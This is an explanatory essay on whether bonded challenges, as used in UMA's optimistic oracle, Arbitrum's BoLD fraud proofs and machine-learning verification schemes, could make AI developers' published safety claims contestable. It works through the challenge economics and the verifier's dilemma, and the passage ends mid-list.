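# Bonded challenges as a way to verify AI developers' safety claims

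## How a bonded challenge works, and what AI developers claim

A bonded challenge is a way to accept claims without checking every one. Someone makes a claim and deposits money behind it. For a fixed time, anyone who thinks the claim is false can deposit money against it. If nobody does, the claim is accepted. Otherwise, a judge decides who is right, and the loser forfeits their deposit, part of which goes to the winner.

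Several blockchain systems work this way. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and programs on it can hold and pay out money without a bank. These programs can't access facts outside the ledger, so if one pays out on an election result, someone has to report the result, and the program's users need some reason to believe the report. A system that brings in such facts is called an oracle. An optimistic oracle accepts each reported fact by default and checks only those that someone challenges. This general approach is called optimistic verification.

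AI developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish safety claims about what their models can do, how the models behave, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. The public has few ways to contest these claims, and a bonded challenge might provide one. As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have posted a bond on a safety claim, so the argument that bonded challenges could help relies on evidence from their other uses.

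### From assertion to payout

UMA, a blockchain protocol that runs an optimistic oracle, sets out the whole sequence in its documentation. In general terms it goes like this:

1. An asserter publishes a claim, the assertion, with instructions for settling it, and deposits a bond.
2. A challenge window opens. UMA's *FAQs* give two hours to two days as the current range.
3. Anyone who thinks the assertion false can become a challenger by posting a bond too. If the window closes without a challenge, the system treats the assertion as true and returns the asserter's bond.
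4. A challenge sends the dispute to a judge, which may be a program, a vote, a panel or a court. UMA's judge is a vote among holders of its token, and a ruling takes two to four days.
5. The loser forfeits the bond, which is known as slashing. The winner gets their own bond back, plus a reward out of the loser's.

UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* gives an example in which each side posts a $10,000 bond. The winner receives $15,000, which is their own bond plus half of the loser's, and UMA keeps the other $5,000. Otherwise, a dishonest asserter who saw an honest challenge coming could challenge their own assertion first from a second account and recover the whole bond. Because UMA keeps half, doing this still costs them $5,000.

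A larger bond makes a false assertion more expensive and a successful challenge more rewarding, but it also ties up honest asserters' money and shuts out challengers who cannot match it. UMA says there is no exact answer for how large the bond should be. It says a challenge window of two hours is usually plenty for simple, frequent questions, while an insurance claim may call for a day or more because the sums are large and the facts need careful thought.

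In one version of UMA's system, the asserter chooses most of these terms. OpenZeppelin (2023), a security firm that audited the code, reported that an asserter can set the length of the window, the size of the bond, the judge, and who may challenge. An asserter could therefore get a false claim through undisputed by setting a very short window or a prohibitively large bond. An AI developer could do the same. If it allowed only two hours to challenge a two-hundred-page risk report, the absence of a challenge would be no evidence that the report was accurate.

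### Why accepting by default is cheap

UMA reports that its oracle settles 99.8% of requests without a vote. The expensive step, in which people weigh evidence together, is therefore needed for only about two requests in a thousand. For the rest, the only cost is having a bond locked up for a few hours. The 99.8% figure measures how rarely people dispute answers. It doesn't measure how often accepted answers are true, because it includes any false assertions that nobody noticed.

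The saving depends on three conditions. First, somebody other than the asserter must be able to check the claim. UMA therefore limits itself to events with "public, credible evidence that voters can independently verify", such as election results and sports scores. Second, somebody must have a reason to spend time checking. In practice that means being paid, and the money is hardest to find where false claims are rare (the verifier's dilemma). Third, the judge must rule correctly. This matters long before any dispute, because both sides act on how they expect the judge to rule. OpenZeppelin points out that when people can predict a correct ruling, posting a false claim or a baseless challenge makes no sense. If they expect the judge to err, a false claim becomes a reasonable gamble, because even an honest challenge might lose.

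### When a challenge pays

Suppose a challenger already has the evidence in hand, so that the cost of finding it is spent. Let *p* be the chance of winning the dispute, *R* the reward for winning and *B* the challenger's own bond. The challenger gains *R* with probability *p* and loses *B* with probability 1 − *p*, for an expected gain of

*pR* − (1 − *p*)*B*.

This is above zero when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *R*).

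With *B* = $100,000 and *R* = $50,000, the threshold is two thirds. A challenger with a 60% chance of winning would lose $10,000 on average, while one with a 75% chance would gain $12,500. These amounts follow UMA's proportions, in which both sides post equal bonds and the winner receives half the loser's bond as a reward. The threshold depends only on the ratio of reward to bond, so with these proportions it stays at two thirds however large the bonds are.

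| Challenger's bond | Reward | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $50,000 | 67% |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| $25,000 | $50,000 | 33% |
| $25,000 | $100,000 | 20% |

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) warn in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* that a small bond for challengers, which lowers the threshold, also invites griefing, meaning disputes filed to harass or delay. They derive the same kind of rule for a system in which a successful challenger takes the asserter's whole bond, and they include the cost of inspection. If the asserter's bond is *b*, the challenger's bond is *γb* and inspection costs *c*, a challenge pays when *p* exceeds (*γ* + *c*/*b*) / (1 + *γ*). With equal bonds and a negligible *c*, the threshold is one half.

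Here *p* is the chance that the judge will rule the claim false, which can differ from the chance that it is false. For example, a challenger might be 90% sure that a claim is false but face a judge who rules correctly 70% of the time. The challenger wins if the claim is false and the judge is right (63%), or if the claim is true and the judge is wrong (3%). The total is 66%, just under the two-thirds threshold, so a challenger motivated only by money would not bring the challenge.

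The finances look worse for a challenger who does not yet have evidence. If one claim in twenty is false, a check always finds the fault and the judge never errs, then checking a claim earns $2,500 on average, one twentieth of the $50,000 reward. A challenger motivated only by money would spend no more than that on checking. Serious investigations of AI systems can cost far more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) puts the cost of AI usage alone at $400,000, in credits that OpenAI paid for. That is 160 times the average earnings from a check, though the comparison is rough because METR was investigating an incident and not a published claim. Bindschaedler and colleagues call the case where no one finds a challenge worthwhile the "absent challenger", and their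 system does not pay anyone to step in when this happens.

### Four kinds of claim

Whether an outsider could ever reach a high *p* depends on what would show the claim to be false. Developers' published claims fall into roughly four kinds by this criterion.

Test scores are the easiest claims to contest. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A challenger disputes such a score by rerunning the test and getting a different result. This requires the same questions, model version and settings, as well as a rule set in advance for how large a difference counts, since two honest runs may well differ a little.

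The same release gives an example of a promise to follow a procedure. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its published safety policy, commits the company to evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When Model Republic asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think was a model running on the older Gemini 3 Pro. To win, a challenger would have to show that the promise applied and that Google had not kept it. Whether it applied depends on whether a score that more than doubles counts as a "material increase" when the underlying model is the old one. Google holds the records that would show whether it kept the promise. Model Republic notes that no independent body settles such disputes before a model ships.

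Other claims compare an estimate with a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers with inside access tried to judge the speed-up. METR could publish its top-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain. An outside challenger would have to dispute the estimate without seeing the evidence behind it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also notes that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative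 thresholds, which leaves no limit for an estimate to exceed.

Claims that a danger is absent are the hardest to settle through a bonded challenge. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the report and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. This criticism is serious, but it does not establish that the risk was higher, so a judge who could slash a bond only for a false claim would have had no grounds to do so. A bond on the narrower claim that the report's evidence supports its conclusion would have been at real risk of being slashed.

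A claim that something is absent can also turn out to be wrong long after it is made. In February, Anthropic published a risk level of "very low", which it later raised to "low". The company wrote that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors use those platforms to give feedback on models' output. Anthropic made the correction months later, long after any challenge window that UMA's users currently set would have closed. Anthropic knew what ran on its own platforms, but an outsider with a bond and a copy of the February report would probably not have found the gap.

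### Checking by invitation

Outsiders already check AI developers' safety claims, but mostly at the developer's request. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. A select few got more, typically under confidential contracts and with developers able to influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Anthropic has since announced deeper, employee-like access for a METR team, which will publish its own risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), though Anthropic can require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The US government's testing before release is also voluntary, and Third Way objects in *Check Before Launch* that a developer can withdraw at any time. Evaluators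 who depend on an invitation tend to be cautious. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the assessors tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies, though they stood by their conclusions. Courts can examine safety claims without a developer's invitation. Eight US state attorneys general have sued OpenAI over what it told consumers about ChatGPT's safety, but their allegations remain untested (Neely, *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, 2026).

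### Bonds and bounties for AI so far

No working scheme seems to put a developer's money behind a safety claim and let challengers try to win the money, though several come close in different ways.

Some projects put bonds on other things that AI systems do. Bindschaedler and colleagues have built a prototype, running on a public test network, in which the operator of an AI agent posts a bond against damage such as deleting too much from a database. The prototype doesn't cover harms whose maximum size nobody can know in advance, such as data leaks and lost reputation. *EigenAI* (2026) and *OVIG* (2026) describe bonds on computation, in which a provider loses money if it did not run or train a model as stated, but neither checks whether the model is safe.

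Other proposals pay people to find faults but require no bond on a claim. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* examines rewards for finding problems in AI systems and warns that developers might make bounty hunters keep their findings private. Breslav (2023) sketched a bounty pool that grows with a model's training cost, with open competition among evaluators before deployment. *Extinction Bounties* proposes fining AI developers for dangerous work and giving the fine to whoever first exposed that work. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, which pay out after a disaster whether or not anyone made a false claim beforehand.

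The closest thing to a bonded safety claim is a protocol that exists only on paper. In *Operator*, Shi and Joo (2025) propose that a party post a bond behind a piece of work. Anyone can then stake money against the result, and the ruling on a dispute can itself be challenged. One of their applications is model evaluation. A team could post a bond when it runs a set of benchmarks and publish every intermediate output for challengers to dispute. It could also claim that a model refuses prohibited requests, and lose the bond to someone who catches the model complying.

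Shi and Joo's central condition is that the bond must exceed the cost of a challenge divided by the probability of an error. If checking costs $20,000 and one result in twenty is wrong, the bond has to be above $400,000. When people think errors are too unlikely to be worth looking for, Shi and Joo suggest funding challengers to investigate regardless of profit. They report no deployment or experiment, and they assume that at least one participant can detect and demonstrate any error at finite cost. They therefore limit the protocol to tasks whose errors people can feasibly expose. People might be able to expose an error in a benchmark score, but those outside Anthropic probably could not expose one in the company's "very low" assessment from February.

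## Arbitrum's fraud proofs, where a machine settles the dispute

Bonded challenges are easiest to run when the claim is about a computation that anyone can repeat. Arbitrum, a system that makes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain cheaper, relies on such claims. A program settles the disputes, so the rulings are about as predictable as possible. The remaining difficulties are mostly about money and time.

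### A second chain that reports to the first

Every computer that fully verifies the Ethereum chain repeats every transaction, which makes Ethereum secure but slow and expensive. An optimistic rollup moves most of that work to a second chain. Someone then posts the resulting state (everyone's balances and the data of every program) to Ethereum as an assertion, which Ethereum accepts unless somebody challenges it. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) puts the value secured by the three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, at over $30 billion in February 2025.

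On Arbitrum One, the main Arbitrum chain, a new assertion appears about once an hour. Ethereum also stores the transactions behind it, in compressed form, but doesn't run them. Anyone can download them, run them and compare the result with the assertion.

Assertions matter most when people withdraw money. Suppose Alice wants to move her funds from Arbitrum back to Ethereum. The program on Ethereum that holds the funds releases them only after an assertion that includes her withdrawal has survived the challenge window. If a false assertion survived, an attacker could use it to take every user's funds.

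### Halving the disputed stretch

Suppose that Daria asserts the result of a computation with 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion, and Charlie gets a different result. Rerunning all the steps on Ethereum would be far too expensive. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024), in *BoLD*, describe the game that Arbitrum originally used to settle such a dispute:

1. Daria posts a short fingerprint of the state that she says the computation had reached at the halfway point.
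2. Charlie compares it with his own run. If Daria's midpoint is wrong, he challenges the first half. If it is right, he challenges the second.
3. Daria posts the midpoint of the half that Charlie chose, and they repeat the process until a single step is left.
4. Daria submits a proof of that step, which a program on Ethereum checks by running the step. If the result matches her claim, she wins. Otherwise, Charlie wins.

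This is known as bisection, and it shrinks a dispute very quickly:

| Halvings | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,099,511,627,776 |
| 10 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 1 |

Doubling the length of the computation adds only one more halving.

Daria can't protect a false final result by choosing her midpoints cleverly. The disputed stretch always starts from a state that both sides accept and ends in one that Charlie rejects. Charlie can pick the first half if her midpoint is false and the second if it is true, so the stretch that remains still starts from a true state and ends in a false one. When only one step is left, Ethereum exposes the error by running it. If Daria is honest, every midpoint she posts is true, so the last step will check out whichever halves Charlie picks.

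Players can also cut the stretch into more than two parts in each round. Cutting it into 32 parts each time, for example, would take 8 rounds instead of 40. The version Arbitrum deployed used a shortcut of this kind.

Arbitrum's current system, BoLD (short for Bounded Liquidity Delay), allows disagreements of up to 2^69 steps. Computing a fingerprint after every step would take too long, so the players narrow their disagreement in three stages. According to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, they first find the block of transactions on which they disagree, then a range of 2^23 instructions (about 8.4 million) within it, and finally a single instruction. Researchers have adapted this game to machine-learning computations, and a method called debate applies a similar idea to arguments.

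### Why the window lasts about a week

An honest party needs several hours to play the whole game, according to Alvarez and colleagues. The challenge window on Arbitrum One is 6.4 days, and nearly all the extra time is there in case somebody stops the challenger's moves from reaching Ethereum.

An attacker who controlled enough of the money staked on Ethereum could decide which blocks the network accepted, and so keep a challenger's moves out. People in the Ethereum community widely believe that they would respond to such an attack within seven days with a hard fork, in which users switch to a version of the ledger that the attacker does not control. The major rollups therefore chose challenge windows of roughly a week.

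Berger and colleagues, most of whom work at Offchain Labs, the company that developed BoLD, examined a cheaper attack. Whoever assembles the next Ethereum block chooses which transactions go into it, so an attacker could bribe them to leave out the challenger's move. The challenger can respond by offering a higher fee. In the simplest version of their model, the window lasts *T* blocks, the defender has to get *N* moves through, and the two sides have budgets of *D* and *A*. The defender offers *D*/*N* for each move. To win, the attacker has to match that offer in all but *N* − 1 of the blocks, so the attacker succeeds only if

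*A* ≥ *D* × (*T* − *N* + 1) / *N*.

A week contains about 50,000 blocks, and an honest party needs at most about 60 moves in BoLD. The attacker therefore needs about $832 for every dollar the defender has. If a successful attacker could steal $10 billion and was willing to spend all of it on bribes, a defender with about $12 million could resist the attack.

By the same formula, the defender would need about $84 million if the window were one day, or 7,200 blocks, and about $1.1 billion if it were two hours, the shortest that UMA's users currently set. These figures are pessimistic, because some of the people who assemble blocks follow a default rule that makes them much harder to bribe. Berger and colleagues estimate that these people account for about 2% of blocks, which is enough to reduce the $12 million to $5.6 million.

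Arbitrum's one-week challenge window is a poor guide to how long challengers should have to dispute an AI developer's claim, because someone challenging a risk report could file a dispute in minutes but might need months to find the evidence.

### Delay attacks and what BoLD changed

Until BoLD replaced it, Arbitrum's original system let only an approved group of just over ten well-known parties post assertions and challenge them. Opening it to everyone would have allowed a delay attack, which Alvarez and colleagues describe. The attacker backs a false assertion with one account and the true assertion with the others. The first account disputes each of the others in turn before it faces an honest party, and each of the others deliberately loses as slowly as the time limit allows. With *N* bonds, the attacker can delay the result by about 2*N* challenge windows. Ten bonds would delay it by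 roughly 20 weeks, during which nobody could complete a new withdrawal.

The attack works because an account can back the true result and still lose by posting a false midpoint. Honest parties couldn't rely on anyone else who backed the same result, so each had to post a separate bond.

BoLD removes this weakness by requiring the asserter to submit a fingerprint of the whole sequence of states, where the final state used to be enough. Only one midpoint fits that fingerprint at each halving, so nobody who backs the true history can sabotage it with a false midpoint. The bond is tied to the claim, regardless of who posted it. If Alice starts to defend a true assertion and then goes offline, Charlie can make the next move without knowing or trusting her.

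All challenges can also run at the same time, so posting more false assertions no longer adds delay. A dispute that starts at the last moment ends within two 6.4-day challenge windows plus a two-day grace period, or about 15 days in total. During the grace period, the Security Council, a committee with emergency powers over the chain, can intervene. BoLD went live on 12 February 2025, and anyone can now challenge an assertion on Arbitrum One.

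### What the bonds are for

An assertion on Arbitrum One requires a bond of 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency). A challenger posts a rival assertion with a bond of the same size, unless they already have a bond in place or someone else has already posted the true result. Two smaller bonds follow as the dispute narrows. These amounts come from Arbitrum's documentation, and the dollar values below use the price on the same page, about $2,560 per ETH.

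| Bond | Amount | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion or rival assertion | 3,600 ETH | $9.2 million |
| Challenge over a range of instructions | 555 ETH | $1.4 million |
| Challenge over a single instruction | 79 ETH | $0.2 million |

A lone challenger with no bonds already posted would therefore need 4,234 ETH, or about $10.8 million, to complete a dispute. An update to the *AIP*, the governance proposal for BoLD, reduced the challenge bonds included in this figure by about 43%, from a total of 1,110 ETH to 634.

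The largest bond, the assertion bond, is meant to deter attackers from causing delays. A dispute holds up every pending withdrawal, whoever is right. Arbitrum's documentation works through a case in which all users try to withdraw at once. In October 2024, the chain held about $3.4 billion in assets from Ethereum. If that money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a week's delay would cost its owners about $3.27 million. The bond was worth almost three times as much, so an attacker who caused the delay would lose far more than the users did. Bonds can be set this way, based on the harm that a false claim or baseless dispute would cause, but someone has to put a price on that harm.

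The two smaller bonds address a different attack, called resource exhaustion. A rich attacker might make so many false claims that honest parties run out of money before they can answer them all, even though they would eventually get their bonds back. For each bond an attacker posts at one level, a defender may have to post one at the level below, so Arbitrum made each bond about 6.5 to 7 times as large as the one below it. After allowing for transaction fees during a price spike, Arbitrum estimates that attackers have to spend $6.46 for every $1 defenders spend.

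Even with this advantage, defenders facing a billion-dollar attack would have to raise about $155 million within days. Arbitrum considered making attackers spend 1,000 times as much as defenders, but a challenger would then have needed a bond of a million ETH, or $2.56 billion. Instead, it offers a contract through which strangers can pool money for a bond. They don't need to trust the person who set up the pool, because each can rerun the transactions to check the assertion before contributing.

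Other researchers doubt that this solves the problem. The abstract of *Fraud proofs war*, a talk at the 2024 Ethereum conference Devcon, notes that designers originally expected a single honest challenger to be enough, but that exhaustion attacks make the matter "much more complex". *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that the three leading designs that let anyone challenge, including BoLD, all have weaknesses.

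A high bond also suits only a chain with a lot of money on it. When Arbitrum's developers planned the move to BoLD, Arbitrum One held about $17 billion by a broader measure, and its sister chain, Nova, held about $46 million. One assertion bond would have equalled about a fifth of the money on Nova. Few people would have had a reason to lock up that much, and a smaller bond would have made delay attacks cheap. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* therefore recommended keeping a list of approved challengers for Nova.

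The FAQ also explains why the bonds are in ETH rather than ARB, Arbitrum's own token. If an attacker seemed to have a chance of winning, the price of ARB might fall. Further bonds would then cost the attacker less, which would improve the attacker's chances and push the price down again. An AI developer that posted its own shares as a bond would create a similar problem, since a serious challenge to its safety claims could reduce the value of the bond.

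### Why a 1% reward can be enough

On Arbitrum One, the people who post challenge bonds in defence of a true assertion share 1% of what the attacker loses, far less than the half that UMA pays. The rest goes to a treasury that Arbitrum's token holders control. Arbitrum kept the reward small to stop honest parties from wasting money in a race to make each move first. A large reward could also help attackers who secretly took both sides, as at UMA.

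With equal bonds and a reward of 1%, a challenger would need a 99% chance of winning for the dispute to pay. A challenger could not expect to be that sure of how a panel of experts would rule. On Arbitrum, however, a challenger can find out beforehand how the dispute will be decided by running the same computation. Checking is also cheap, since computing the heaviest part of a dispute costs about $2.50, according to the FAQ.

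The system still needs someone to watch for false assertions. Anyone can run a "watchtower", a program that checks assertions and raises an alarm if one is false, without posting a bond. Users whose money is at risk have a good reason to run one, but they may assume that somebody else is doing it. Arbitrum acknowledges this problem, known as the verifier's dilemma, and cites research which found that unless people are paid to check, there is no stable outcome in which they always do. Its documentation suggests that later versions could include "attention challenges", which would reward people who could show that they had checked. *Looking for Attention* (2025) develops a similar idea, in which validators face random tests of whether they are monitoring the chain. A developer's safety claims would attract fewer natural watchers, because a false one would not usually cost the checker money.

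### How often real disputes happen

At one an hour, Arbitrum One has had roughly 16,000 assertions since BoLD went live. There does not seem to be a public count of disputes on Arbitrum One, or a well-documented case in which a challenger had to defeat a false assertion there. Even the demonstration in Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* replays disputes from Arbitrum Sepolia, a test network.

The lack of known disputes is better evidence of accuracy for Arbitrum than it would be for UMA's oracle. The transactions remain on Ethereum, so anyone can rerun them after the window has closed, and a theft of users' funds would be hard to miss. The lack of disputes is much weaker evidence that the defences would hold against a determined attacker. The figures for censorship and exhaustion come from models, mostly by people who helped design the system, and no large attack seems to have tested them.

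### Why one honest challenger is enough

In BoLD, a single honest challenger will defeat a false assertion even if a thousand accounts back it, whereas an honest minority would lose a vote. This guarantee holds as long as the challenger's money lasts and the moves reach Ethereum in time, and it depends on three features of the system.

The first is an automatic judge. Ethereum runs the last disputed step, so neither side's reputation or eloquence affects the result. The program that does this can still contain mistakes. *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* reports that an audit in January 2026 found flaws in a fallback proof system for Optimism, and the chains that used it had to upgrade. Some designers no longer rely on challenges alone. The specification for Base requires an asserter to supply a proof along with the bond, either a mathematical proof that the computation was correct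 or a certificate from secure hardware.

Arbitrum's system still relies on people to refund some bonds. The program on Ethereum can determine which assertion was true, but not which of the smaller bonds backed honest moves, as the Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD* explains. The foundation handles those refunds, so a challenger has to trust it to some extent.

The guarantee also requires public inputs. Charlie can contradict Daria only because he has the same starting state and transactions. If Daria could keep some of the transactions secret, Charlie could not run the computation himself, so he would not know which half to challenge.

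Finally, the computation has to be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result. Otherwise, Daria and Charlie could both run it honestly and reach different states. Bisection would still narrow their dispute to a single step, but the loser would forfeit a bond without having made a false claim.

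## Bonded checks on machine-learning computations

Running an AI model is a computation too, so in principle a fraud proof could settle a dispute over what a model produced. Researchers have built systems on this idea, but they had to deal with two problems that matter much less on Arbitrum. Honest runs of the same model can give different results, and checking can cost far more than the checker is likely to earn.

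### Disputing a model's output

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) applies Arbitrum's approach to AI models. A server posts a model's output along with a stake. Validators, who also have stakes, can rerun the model during the challenge window and dispute the output through bisection.

The main obstacle was the size of AI models. For the blockchain to check the last instruction, both sides have to run the computation on a simple simulated computer, which has at most 4 GB of memory and can't use the graphics chips (GPUs) that make AI models fast. A version of the language model LLaMA with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) takes up about 26 GB.

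Conway and colleagues therefore split the game into two stages. An AI model is a long series of large operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. In the first stage, both sides run whole operations at full speed on their own hardware and find the first one they disagree on. Only that operation goes to the simulated computer, where a second round of bisection finds the disputed instruction. For a model with 1,000 operations of a billion instructions each, the two sides track about a billion states instead of a trillion. With this design, an ordinary PC with 32 GB of memory can handle the 7-billion-parameter model.

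One honest validator is enough to get a false output rejected, as on Arbitrum. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten validators has a 50% chance of being malicious, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest. This assumes that the validators don't influence each other and that an honest one checks the output.

### Why honest runs disagree

AI models mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Because of rounding, the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

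GPUs split long sums among many small processors, and the order of the additions can depend on the chip, the software and even how many requests the server is handling at once. Different orders can give slightly different results. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the seventh decimal place can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

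Conway and colleagues avoid this problem by converting the model to fixed-point numbers, which give the same results on every machine, and using software that makes any remaining floating-point operations consistent. They also fix the random seed, the number that determines a computer's apparently random choices. The converted model can be slightly less accurate, and it is not exactly the model a company would normally run.

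### Rerunning a model exactly

*EigenAI* describes a system that uses floating-point arithmetic and controls everything that affects rounding. Each request specifies the model, GPU type, software versions and random seed, and custom routines always add numbers in the same order. An operator runs the request, signs a receipt and publishes the request and response in encrypted form. If someone files a full challenge, a committee drawn from people with money staked on the network reruns the request, and each member votes on whether the output matches the operator's byte for byte.

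In tests with 1,000 prompts, two separate machines with NVIDIA's H100 chips gave identical results in all 10,000 runs. The results still matched when the developers changed how many requests the machines handled together or gave them other work at the same time. None of the results matched between an H100 and an older NVIDIA chip, the A100, so a challenger needs the same kind of chip as the operator. Faulty memory can also break the match, so operators must turn on error correction. These controls add only about 1.8% to the response time.

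The rulings require more trust than Arbitrum's. The design assumes that the holders of at least two thirds of the stake behave honestly. Committee members decrypt and rerun requests inside secure enclaves, which are parts of a computer meant to hide data even from its owner, so users also have to trust that hardware. Someone who detects a false output can't overturn it alone, whereas on Arbitrum they could. The voting rule also favours challengers, because an output needs two thirds of the votes to survive. An honest operator therefore loses the stake if slightly more than a third of the committee votes against it. *EigenAI* gives no measured cost for a challenge.

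### Allowing for small differences

The system in *OVIG* tolerates small differences instead of eliminating them. It covers training, in which a computer adjusts a model's parameters over many steps. Each step uses a gradient, a list of numbers that indicate how changing each parameter would affect the model's errors. A customer who pays another company to train a model can check the work as follows:

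1. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and all the settings, including the random seed.
2. The provider trains the model, saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and posts a fingerprint of all the checkpoints.
3. A random draw then picks the intervals to audit. The provider can no longer change the checkpoints without being caught.
4. Members of a committee repeat the training in each chosen interval. They compare the gradients at the end of their own run with those at the provider's next checkpoint.
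5. If the differences exceed a tolerance in any chosen interval, the provider loses the payment and some or all of a deposit.

The researchers set the tolerance by measuring how much honest runs differed across ten kinds of GPU, then tripled it to be safe. Even the original tolerance wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. With the tripled tolerance, the highest rate of wrong rejections was 1.1%, when they set the tolerance using one dataset and applied it to another.

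Even these low rates matter, because a single rejection is enough to punish the provider. If the committee audits 25 intervals, each with an independent 1.1% chance of a wrongful rejection, an honest provider would lose money about 24% of the time. A provider would be wise to insist on a tolerance measured for the specific job.

The researchers also tested whether the check would catch cheating. It caught every case in which they skipped a tenth of the data in a step, reused old gradients, lowered the numerical precision or altered the data. They then tried a subtler attack, in which a provider who knows the tolerance nudges the model towards chosen wrong answers. The attack changed 86 of 100 targeted answers from the language model Qwen3-4B when there was no check, but none when the provider had to stay within the tolerance.

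These results apply only to intervals that the committee opens. If there are 500 intervals and the committee audits 25, a provider who cheats in just one has a 95% chance of escaping. One who cheats in 50 has about a 93% chance of being caught. Rarer audits therefore require larger deposits, as the estimates in *OVIG* for a million training steps show:

| Intervals audited | Extra computing | Committee's cost | Provider's deposit |
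|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 500 (1%) | 3.1% | $1.24 | $2,436 |
| 25 of 500 (5%) | 14.3% | $6.20 | $493 |
| 50 of 500 (10%) | 28.4% | $12.40 | $256 |
| 75 of 500 (15%) | 42.4% | $18.60 | $181 |

The sums are small because the example trains only about 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters. The scheme relies on an honest majority of the committee and an honestly measured tolerance. It also offers no privacy, since the committee has to see the training data and the checkpoints. AI developers would probably not accept that for their main models.

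### The verifier's dilemma

OVIG's committee earns a fee whatever it finds. Most bonded challenges pay only people who find a false claim, which creates the verifier's dilemma.

Suppose a check costs $20,000 and always reveals the truth, and a successful challenge pays $50,000. If a fraction *q* of claims is false, a check earns $50,000 × *q* − $20,000 on average. This is above zero only if more than 40% of claims are false, and few people would trust a system with so many false claims. For checking to pay at a lower rate, the reward has to exceed $20,000 / *q*, the same rule that Shi and Joo apply to bonds:

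| Share of claims that are false | Reward at which checking breaks even |
|---|---|
| 40% | $50,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 |
| 5% | $400,000 |
| 1% | $2 million |
| 0.1% | $20 million |

If two competing checkers examine every claim and each is equally likely to file the challenge first, all of these rewards have to double.

The share of false claims also depends on how often people check. Conway and colleagues model this as a game between an asserter, who decides whether to cheat, and a checker, who decides whether to check. Checking costs the checker *C*, and honest work costs the asserter the same amount. The checker earns a reward *R* for catching a false claim and loses *L* if one gets through. The asserter gains *V* from cheating successfully and loses a stake *S* if caught.

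The game has no stable outcome in which the asserter never cheats. If that were so, the checker would stop checking, and cheating would pay again. In the only stable outcome, both sides act at random, with these probabilities:

chance of cheating = *C* / (*R* + *L*)

chance of checking = (*V* + *C*) / (*V* + *S*)

If a check still costs $20,000, the reward is still $50,000, and the checker loses nothing when a false claim gets through, the asserter cheats 40% of the time, which is the rate at which checking breaks even.

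The formula for the cheating rate does not include the asserter's stake *S*. When the stake rises, less checking deters the asserter, so the checker checks less and cheating stays just as common. A bigger bond reduces cheating only if it also increases the checker's reward, as it does at UMA, where the winner gets half of the loser's bond. Arbitrum pays challengers a much smaller share, but its users have a lot to lose from a false assertion. In this example, a checker who stood to lose $1.95 million would reduce the cheating rate to 1%.

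Unlike the asserter in this model, real AI developers may have other reasons to be honest, such as their reputation, and may publish false claims by mistake.

### Paying for checks that find nothing

One remedy is to plant errors. Truebit, an early protocol for moving computations off the Ethereum blockchain, occasionally makes an asserter submit a wrong result on purpose and pays a jackpot to whoever catches it. Checkers can't tell planted errors from real ones, so they have to look for both.

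Planted errors keep checking worthwhile even when nobody cheats, but they don't make it cheaper. If each check costs $20,000 and 1% of claims contain planted errors, the jackpot for finding one has to be at least $2 million, so that the average payout per check covers its cost. Someone also has to create the errors. An organiser could alter a few answers in the published record of a benchmark run and later reveal which ones. Planting a false statement in a risk report would be harder to justify, because people might rely on it before it was revealed.

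Conway and colleagues use an attention challenge instead, which fines validators who don't check:

1. The asserter computes the answer but at first publishes only a fingerprint of it, combined with the asserter's own blockchain address.
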